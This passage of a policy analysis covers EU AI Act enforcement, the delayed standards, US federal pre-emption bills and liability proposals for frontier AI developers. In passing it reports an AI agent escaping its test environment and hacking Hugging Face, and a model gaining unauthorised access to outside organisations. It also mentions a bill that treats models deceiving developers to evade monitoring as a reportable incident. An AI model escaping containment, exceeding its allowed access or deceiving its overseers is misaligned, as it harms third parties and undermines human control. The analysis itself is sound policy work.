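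Signing the code provides only a partial safe harbour. According to the Parliament's briefing, the code, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

Whether a developer gains by signing the code depends a lot on how likely it thinks a fine is. Suppose its annual turnover is €10 billion, which makes the maximum fine €300 million. Following the code costs €20 million a year. Designing its own measures costs €8 million, and documenting and defending them costs another €4 million. Refusing to sign therefore saves €8 million a year, which pays off if refusing raises the yearly chance of a maximum fine by less than about 2.7 percentage points.

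The Commission could not fine anyone for the first year, so developers who declined to sign faced no risk during that time. Signing also required little of developers, since the Commission had promised to be patient and several of the largest signatories had already published safety policies. The long list of signatories in August 2025 is therefore weak evidence that developers feared the alternative. They may have wanted good relations with a regulator that would soon gain enforcement powers.

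The Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that the final code imposed "a disproportionate burden", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). But xAI objected mainly to the chapters that had little to do with safety. Because developers could sign one chapter at a time, the EU got xAI's commitment on safety, which it might have lost if xAI had had to accept or reject the whole code.

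The 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, slightly reduced the pressure on companies that refuse to sign a code. The old Article 56(6), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. The amendment removed that power on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. Article 56(9), on common rules, is unchanged, but the Commission has already found the 2025 code adequate, so it seems able to issue common rules only if it reverses that finding.

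### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order a company to fix problems (Article 93) and fine it (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Yicai. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

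Before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the first months of enforcement would decide whether developers treated the code as "a serious compliance framework or a voluntary gesture". The office moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes that the office expected them to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the office is using the code to judge even companies that rejected it.

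*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. The blog post *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes one set of questions about safety and another about copyright and transparency. It says the second set was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office or had not published summaries of their training data. A single blog is weak evidence, but this would fit the Commission's warning that developers who engaged less would get more questions.

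Companies that signed the code also faced scrutiny. Over the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the two signatories had volunteered were insufficient and asked them for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

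These cases expose weaknesses in enforcement and scope. Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. A duty to report serious incidents was already in force, but the office could not yet enforce it. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) may be an obstacle because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. A frontier model can cause harm before its release, so a broad reading of the exemption would leave a large gap in the default.

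*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Several organisations and researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on the developers' own declarations. According to Agence Europe, the office had reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, which is few to check the claims of more than 30 companies.

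No fine had been reported by early December 2026, but four months is too short a time to expect one. The requests show that the office is willing to use its new powers, but a developer deciding whether to sign the code still has to guess the eventual consequences of refusing.

The 2026 amendment gave the office another way to secure cooperation. Under the new Article 75b, a company under investigation can offer commitments, and the office can make them binding and close the case. The office can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information. This works somewhat like a snap-back, except that the office must decide to reopen the case. Daily penalties for breaking a commitment can reach 5 per cent of average daily turnover. The article covers AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

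### The standards that did not arrive

The fallbacks for high-risk systems were tested harder, because the standards were late. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards the Act would need. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a revised one of August 2025. The first standard, on how companies should manage quality, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still unfinished.

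Article 41 was written partly for missed deadlines. But Commission officials told EU lawmakers they were not considering common specifications, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*. They may have expected the standards to arrive within the "reasonable period" that Article 41 allows. Writing specifications would also have taken time and technical staff, and the Commission would have had to repeal them once the standards were ready.

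Instead, the Commission asked lawmakers in November 2025 to change the dates, four months after refusing to postpone anything. It proposed an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explaining that consultations that year had revealed problems with putting the Act into practice.

Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III uses would have started on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products a year later. The Commission proposed to start them six and twelve months, respectively, after it confirmed that companies had enough support, such as standards, specifications or guidelines, and no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, made those deadlines the fixed start dates.

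The old start date put pressure on lawmakers, because if their talks had failed, the duties would have applied in August without the standards. They had hoped for a deal in April 2026, but a dispute over the products in Annex I held them up, as Mondaq reported. The European Parliament held its final vote on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse. The ban may have been easier to pass in a bill that had to become law by August, though it might well have passed alone.

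### Who gains when standards are late

Companies that make high-risk systems help write the standards, since company experts do much of the work in standards committees. It therefore matters whether a delay helps these companies. The table shows the position for an Annex III use.

| Version | When the duties start | What a company gains if the standards slip by six months |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | Nothing, unless lawmakers postpone the duties |
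| Commission's proposal | Six months after the Commission confirms there is enough support, or 2 December 2027 if earlier | Up to six more months without the duties |
| Adopted amendment | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless lawmakers postpone the duties again |

Suppose a company saves €1 million for each month the duties are delayed. Under the Commission's proposal, if the standards were ready and the Commission confirmed this on 2 December 2026, the duties would begin on 2 June 2027. If the standards were delayed until June 2027, the duties would begin in December 2027, and the company would save €6 million. Under the adopted amendment, the same delay would save the company nothing and would cut its time to prepare with the standards from twelve months to six.

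Under the Commission's version, quick work on the standards would have protected the public earlier, and companies would usually have had six months to prepare with proper guidance. But it would have rewarded the people best placed to slow the standards down. The start date would also have depended on the Commission's judgement of what counts as enough support, which companies would have lobbied to influence.

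The original Act gave companies better reasons to want the standards finished. Some manufacturers can normally certify their own products if they follow the relevant product standards. Article 43(3) lets them keep doing so for a high-risk AI product only if they have also applied AI standards or common specifications covering all the requirements. Otherwise, they could need an outside body to assess the product, which takes time and money. The amendment keeps this rule, so those manufacturers still have a reason to want the standards finished on time.

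All of this depends on companies believing that the duties will start on time. Suppose missing standards would cost a company an extra €3 million if they do, but a further one-year postponement would save it €12 million. The company can then expect to gain from late standards if it thinks the chance that they lead to a postponement is above 20 per cent. An estimate that high might have seemed optimistic before 2026, but companies have now seen lawmakers postpone the duties once because standards were late.

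### Was the postponement justified?

The first argument for delay is that it would have been unfair to make companies meet demanding technical requirements without the standards that the EU had told them to expect. In the amendment, lawmakers explained that the missing standards and guidance threatened to raise companies' costs so much that keeping the original date was unjustified. Small firms would probably have suffered most, because they can't easily pay lawyers and engineers to interpret the Act. Banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

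The regulators were not ready either. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would act as their contact point for enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to the Yicai article. If the duties had started on time, some countries might have enforced them while others could not.

The same fact also supports the main criticism. National governments had missed their own deadline, and then voted through the Council to postpone the duties their authorities were supposed to enforce. The Commission had declined to use its power to write specifications, and then cited the lack of them as a reason for delay. As with the US Congress and its budget cuts, the people who were late could also cancel the consequence.

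*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* criticises the delay from the opposite direction. Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment's changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave the EU more time. On this view, companies will face the same excessive requirements in December 2027. Supporters of strict rules and supporters of lighter ones can therefore both dislike the postponement, because it leaves open how strict the rules should be.

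The 16-month delay also gives companies more time to launch high-risk systems that may stay exempt after the duties begin. Article 111(2) exempts most such systems already on the market by then, unless the company later changes their design significantly. The amendment makes clear that if a company has sold even one unit of a model before that date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

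The amendment does little to prevent further delays to the standards. It directs the Commission to have guidance and other support ready "in due time", and sets dates for some of it. A template for monitoring products after their sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties start. But no specification takes effect automatically if the standards are still missing. Lawmakers could have required the Commission to publish draft specifications by the end of 2026 and let companies rely on them from a fixed date if no standard was ready. The US Food and Drug Administration's proposed food labels became law in much the same way. Companies would then have had specifications to follow, and the standards bodies would have known that companies could use the Commission's text if theirs was late.

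Frontier developers got no such postponement for their models, because the amendment did not change the start dates for Articles 53 and 55. The code is probably a large part of the reason, since the Commission could point to it if a developer complained that it didn't know how to comply.

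## The US contest over state AI laws

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. If Congress passes nothing, state AI laws stay in force and more states add their own, so state law is the reversion point for every federal negotiation. Since 2025 the White House and members of Congress have tried several times to change that reversion point, first by seeking to displace state laws without replacing them, and later by offering federal duties in exchange.

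### Why state laws give developers a reason to bargain

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to apply from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. All three laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires outside audits.

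Suppose state laws now cost a developer $10 million a year, and it expects that to rise to $50 million as more states legislate. A federal law that replaced them all with duties costing $30 million would be worse for the developer than today's rules but better than the ones it expects. If Congress displaced the state laws without imposing any duties, the developer would pay nothing even if later talks on federal duties failed, so it would have no reason to accept duties costing even $5 million.

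Most of this pressure comes from laws that states have not yet passed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that the transparency rules in the three existing laws are nearly identical, so a developer that has written its documents for California has done most of the work of complying in New York and Illinois. California's rules are also easy to satisfy. xAI meets them with a short framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. A developer that expected no further state laws would gain little from a federal replacement.

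The federal government can also act without a new law. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, because officials worried about the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic withdrew the model from all users to avoid breaking the order, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Bullock expects more improvised orders like this if Congress does not legislate. That gives developers a second reason to want a federal law, though it would protect them only if it limited the government's use of such powers.

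### Pre-emption with nothing in return

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains. The moratorium would have imposed no federal safety duties on developers in exchange.

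The bill was going through reconciliation, which bars provisions unrelated to the budget, so senators tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. A state that kept enforcing its AI laws could have lost funding. Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws such as those protecting children, but Blackburn soon abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

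The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. But the vote showed that pre-emption without federal duties on developers could not pass, even inside a bill that the majority badly wanted. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the moratorium would have moved the reversion point from state law to almost nothing. For ten years, anyone who wanted federal safety rules would have had little to offer developers.

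President Trump tried a different approach on 11 December 2025, issuing an executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Davis Wright Tremaine reports that it directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also created a Justice Department task force to sue states and put some of their broadband funding at risk.

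A president cannot displace state law by executive order, so these laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress acts. The order could still weaken the states' influence on developers. If the developer in the example thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that courts will strike down the state laws, its expected cost without a federal deal falls from $50 million to $30 million, so it would save nothing by accepting federal duties that cost $30 million.

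### The Great American AI Act

As late as March 2026, the White House wanted Congress to pre-empt state laws without creating a new body to write AI rules. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a pre-emption bill. Bullock recounts that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, eventually agreed, citing Mythos as a reason. On 4 June they published a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

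The draft's strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. These are risks that a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. These developers would also have to hire a licensed outside auditor twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems.

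Developers with more than $50 million in revenue would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that hired its auditor 30 days late could owe $30 million. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that state laws cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million.

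The draft would therefore require disclosure, incident reporting and access for evaluators, but it would not require developers to delay releases. Zweifel-Keegan notes that no federal agency could veto a release. The draft also contains nothing like the waiting period that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November. A developer could be fined for refusing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but Bullock finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged its safety measures inadequate and the developer ignored the advice.

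In return, developers would get three years of pre-emption, during which states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how companies deploy and use AI, and general laws, such as those on product liability and civil rights, would still apply.

This fits the idea that the spread of state laws made supporters of pre-emption willing to accept duties, since Obernolte had backed a moratorium that included no duties a year earlier. But Mythos had also changed minds in Washington, and the 99 to 1 vote had shown that Republicans needed Democratic support. There is less evidence that developers wanted to accept duties in exchange for pre-emption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour.

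### What returns after three years

The sections on transparency and audits "cease to have effect" three years after enactment unless Congress renews them. Pre-emption ends on the same day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. But the federal duties don't all begin when pre-emption does.

| Time after enactment | State laws on model development | Federal duties |
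|---|---|---|
| At once | Displaced | Developers report on new models when they release them |
| By 180 days | Displaced | The government opens a channel for incident reports |
| By one year | Displaced | Large developers publish frameworks and hire auditors |
| Three years | Enforceable again | These duties end |

Developers would get three years of pre-emption in exchange for about two years of the most demanding duties. During the first year, neither the states nor the federal government could make a large developer publish a safety framework. Audits could also start late, because developers would be allowed to hire only auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and CAISI would first have to write the licensing rules.

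Pre-emption stops a state from applying a law but does not repeal it. When the three years ended, the laws in California, New York and Illinois would normally become enforceable again, unless the states had repealed them. But by then the models would be several years more advanced than when legislators wrote the laws in 2025 and 2026.

States might struggle to prepare new laws before pre-emption expires. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would bar states from establishing, keeping in effect or enforcing laws on model development. A state could try to pass a law that took effect only after pre-emption expired, but developers could argue that passing it still counted as establishing a law. If pre-emption were not renewed, developers would therefore probably face weaker state laws than if states had continued to legislate.

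Because the sections expire separately, Congress could renew pre-emption, the federal duties, both or neither. Suppose the returning state laws would cost a developer $50 million a year and the duties $30 million.

| What Congress renews | Developer's yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Pre-emption only | $0 |
| Pre-emption and the duties | $30 million |
| Neither | $50 million |
| The duties only | $80 million |

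The developer would rather Congress renewed both pre-emption and the federal duties than let both expire, and the sponsors presumably want both renewed too. But it would do best if Congress renewed only pre-emption, and it could lobby for that in a large bill that had to pass for other reasons. Congress could rule this out from the start by making pre-emption last only as long as the duties stay in force. Developers who wanted to keep state laws out would then have to support the duties too.

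A deadlock over renewal would also hurt the public. Auditors would lose their federal right of access, and of the three state laws that would come back into force, only the Illinois one requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Congress might instead pass short extensions, as it has with the 2015 cybersecurity law, which the draft would renew until 2035.

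### Does a federal floor become a ceiling?

The draft's supporters see the expiry date as a safeguard. It would force Congress "to remain engaged" as technology and court decisions change, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backs the draft, made the same point in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). She also warned that fifty different state laws would make America fall behind China. In a joint article quoted by DLA Piper, the two sponsors argue that people's protection should not depend on where they live, because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all fifty.

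Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor, which states can exceed, into a "federal ceiling", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could tighten some federal rules on model development, but states that thought them too weak could not add their own. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

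The federal rules would be stricter than existing state laws in allowing larger fines, requiring more frequent audits and letting the Commerce Department set minimum standards for the documents developers publish. State attorneys general could also sue to enforce them. Carson's objection therefore applies more strongly to future state laws than to existing ones. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, largely because it would block laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

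Nobody knows exactly how many state laws the draft would displace. Trahan's office says it would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models. The office says it would also pre-empt a second California law, which requires developers to summarise their training data, and part of a third California law, on watermarking. Roll Call notes that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalising and pre-empting. Bullock expects the clause to displace more, including parts of a Texas law that ban developing AI for certain harmful purposes, and possibly state laws on child safety in chatbots.

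A company may have to change how it trains a model to comply with a rule about how people use it. Bullock compares this to *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, a power federal law reserved to the federal government. A court might treat a chatbot law the same way if developers could comply only by changing how they train their models. Developers also keep training and updating models after release, so American Action Forum asks where development ends and deployment begins.

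Bullock would narrow pre-emption so that each federal duty replaced only the matching state duties. This would protect other state laws but could make the deal less attractive to developers. If a federal law costing $30 million displaced only half of the expected $50 million in state costs, the developer in the example would pay $55 million, which is $5 million more than with no federal law. A narrow trade is more likely to appeal to developers if the federal duties overlap heavily with state duties.

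The three-year limit is a partial answer to Carson. Developers would need another vote to keep state laws blocked, which is much better for opponents of pre-emption than a permanent ceiling. But the federal duties would expire along with pre-emption, so opponents who had come to rely on the audits might reluctantly vote to renew both.

### SB 53's federal-compliance clause

California has a narrower way to avoid duplicating federal rules. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of critical safety incidents, designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute. The federal standard must deal with catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It does not have to require reports to California.

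A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal standard instead. While it follows that standard, it counts as meeting California's reporting duty, but breaking the federal standard also violates SB 53. If the federal standard stops meeting the conditions, the office must withdraw the designation, and the state duty applies again.

California's approach works somewhat like a snap-back, because the state sets its own rule aside only while an adequate federal one exists. The Great American AI Act would displace state duties before most of the federal ones had begun, leaving a gap in the first year. Congress could close that gap by adopting California's condition, so that each state duty stayed in force until a federal duty at least as strict had started.

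The clause covers incident reports but not safety frameworks, and it applies only if the office chooses to designate a federal standard. It would do almost nothing for a developer mainly worried about new laws in other states. Still, it shows that a state can spare companies duplicate paperwork while keeping its fallback.

### The later bills and the November elections

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of their draft into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework and hire someone to check that they followed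 it. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, licensed organisations would also judge whether the safety measures were good enough.

The July bill changes which incidents developers must report. The June draft counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a critical safety incident. The bill replaces this with harm that results from a catastrophic risk, so a developer might not have to report a failed safeguard that caused no harm. But it also adds a category for models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

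Its deadlines also work differently from a hammer provision. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year even if the department had not set those requirements. As in the EU, if the regulator were late, companies would have a duty but little guidance. The department could later raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending to exempt more developers, but the bill does not let it lower them.

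By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senators were meanwhile discussing a larger deal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. In exchange, the draft would override state AI laws.

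John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a draft with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not published it, so nobody outside the talks could tell how many state laws it would displace or for how long. The draft would still go further than the House proposals on safety, because the government could delay a risky release rather than only learn about it.

The November elections made it harder to displace state laws without major concessions. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though a federal standard is possible. Unless the House bill passes before the new Congress begins, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

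Trump can veto what Democrats pass, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so neither party can easily change the reversion point alone. That protects state laws and should make developers more willing to accept federal duties, particularly if they expect states to pass stricter rules in 2027. But Democrats disagree about what to demand in exchange for limiting state laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment", according to Bullock. Developers may also prefer to wait for the 2028 elections.

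### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has also sought promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. On 3 December the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

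The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses the December date faces no automatic legal penalty. Under the June draft, by contrast, a large developer that failed to hire an auditor on time could be fined up to $1 million a day. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, including by making false promises, but it would have to choose to bring a case and then prove deception. The administration could also pressure a company in other ways, as it did with export controls in June, but that too would require a new decision.

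The December date may still have some effect. All six companies made their promise publicly, and hiring an auditor is easy to verify, so a company that failed to hire one would stand out. The effect is harder to predict if the standards due in January arrive late or turn out weak, since the companies could then keep their promises without changing much.

The Accord doesn't displace any state laws, so it leaves the reversion point unchanged. If the companies keep their commitments, a federal law could seem less urgent. If one of them misses the December deadline, state legislators will have an argument for making outside audits compulsory, as Illinois already has.

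## Defaults proposed for frontier AI developers

Under several proposals, developers would lose more by doing nothing than they would under the voluntary White House Accord. Some rely on lawsuits, and one would stop a developer from using a powerful new model in its own research for two or three months.

| Proposal | What happens if nobody acts | Way out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified private oversight | People harmed by misuse of a model can sue its developer | Join a certifier and pass its yearly audit | A private certifier, under a government commission |
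| Defence for following a standard | The developer goes to court without that defence | Follow a recognised standard | Usually a judge, after the harm |
| Waiting period | A much stronger model cannot help build the next one for 60 to 90 days | Wait | Nobody, unless an agency extends the wait |
| Approval of government uses | Federal agencies cannot use AI for certain purposes | Win a vote in Congress for a specific system | Congress and the president |
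| Chip deal with China | US limits on chip sales to China continue, and so does the race | Agree to slow down together | The two governments |

### Liability unless a developer joins private oversight

In the United States, people harmed by a company's carelessness can usually sue for compensation under tort law, which varies by state. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes tort liability as the country's current default for governing frontier AI. It proposes reducing that liability for developers who opt into private oversight.

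A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit it once a year and certify it if it met the standards. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over a user's misuse of its model. If a criminal used the model to break into a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer.

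A certified developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so it probably would not cover the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

Ball has several objections to leaving misuse to the courts. Judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real safety standards, shaped by the facts of whichever cases came first. Lawyers tend to sue the richest company involved, whether or not it is most at fault. Victims receive only about half the money awarded in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Ball also compares AI to electricity, noting that nobody sues a power company when a customer uses its electricity to commit fraud.

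The comparison with a power company is the weakest part of the argument. A power company cannot see what its customers are doing, but a developer can often monitor how people use its model and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit use among the tasks for which only developers can take primary responsibility. Developers are best placed to prevent some kinds of misuse, and *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer published by the Institute for Law & AI, advises lawmakers to identify the harm and whoever is best placed to prevent it.

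Dario Amodei opposes this kind of exchange. He wants regulation in addition to liability, and writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, offered developers less protection. In one version, the state's attorney general would have licensed the private bodies, and courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The bill did not pass that year. Ball mentions a similar presumption as a possible compromise, along with limiting the full protection to incidents that cause less than, say, $500 million in property damage.

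Ball took much of the idea from a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their design, a government licenses several private regulators, and companies must choose one but can switch between them. A developer that did nothing would be breaking the law. In Ball's design, it would keep its ordinary liability, so certifiers would have to offer developers something better than that liability as well as compete with each other.

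### When joining pays

Whether a developer joins a voluntary scheme depends on how much liability it expects if it stays out. For example, a developer might have to pay $40 million a year to join, mostly for safety work and audits, and still expect $10 million a year in liability as a member, for a total cost of $50 million a year. It would stay out if it expected lawsuits to cost $30 million a year outside the scheme, but if it expected them to cost $90 million, it would join and save $40 million.

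| Situation | Yearly cost outside | Yearly cost inside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low liability | $30 million | $50 million | Stay out |
| High liability | $90 million | $50 million | Join |
| High liability, but bankruptcy limits what the developer pays | $42 million | $50 million | Stay out |
| Low liability and a lax certifier | $30 million | $15 million | Join, but do little safety work |

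The third row assumes that $30 million of the $90 million comes from ordinary claims and $60 million from a 0.6 per cent yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. If the developer would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, it expects to lose only $12 million a year to the disaster, because the victims would bear the rest. Its expected liability falls to $42 million, so it no longer joins. The richest developers could pay far more than $2 billion, but not enough to cover the worst disasters that people fear from AI.

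A law could require developers outside the scheme to insure themselves against such claims, so that they pay for more of the risk in advance, but insurers might refuse to cover them. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines, aeroplanes and sports equipment struggling to afford insurance or unable to get it.

In the last row, a lax certifier charges $5 million and requires almost no safety work. Even a developer with little to fear from lawsuits joins, so the scheme could attract every company in the industry while improving safety very little.

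Ball anticipated this. If a certifier behaves negligently, the commission can revoke its licence, and all the developers it certified lose their protection. A developer with $90 million of outside liability would lose $80 million if it went a year without protection. But it saves $35 million a year by choosing the lax certifier, so it has a reason to choose a rigorous one only if it thinks the yearly chance of revocation is above about 44 per cent. A chance that high seems unlikely, especially if several large developers share a certifier. The commission would then have to expose them all to lawsuits at once, and bank regulators have rarely used penalties that drastic. Fines, or a bond that a negligent certifier would forfeit, would be easier to use.

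When protection depends on having a certificate instead of on how much care the developer took, the developer can lose its financial incentive to adopt safeguards the certifier doesn't require. For example, a monitoring system might cost $15 million a year and prevent $40 million a year of harm from misuse. If courts would make the developer pay for half of that harm, the system would save it $20 million a year in liability, so it would have reason to buy the system. Under Ball's full protection, the system would save the developer nothing, and the developer would buy it only if the certifier required it. The scheme could then leave the public less safe than ordinary liability would. SB 813's presumption reduces this problem because a victim could still win by showing that the developer had skipped an obvious safeguard.

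### Defences for following a standard

Some states have already tied legal protection to voluntary standards. Legislators most often mention the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* surveys these state laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

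Texas offers companies a defence if they comply with the NIST framework or another recognised one. Colorado's original AI Act required companies that used high-risk AI to follow such a framework, and also offered a defence to those that did. A state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards. California and New York only require frontier developers to disclose how they handle recognised standards. Montana requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to take such standards into account.

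The Texas defence gives a frontier developer a fairly weak reason to act, partly because only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act. The NIST framework is also an easy standard to meet. It calls for companies to identify, measure and manage their risks, but sets no maximum level of risk. Two developers could follow it and find the same dangerous ability in their models, yet one might release its model and the other hold it back.

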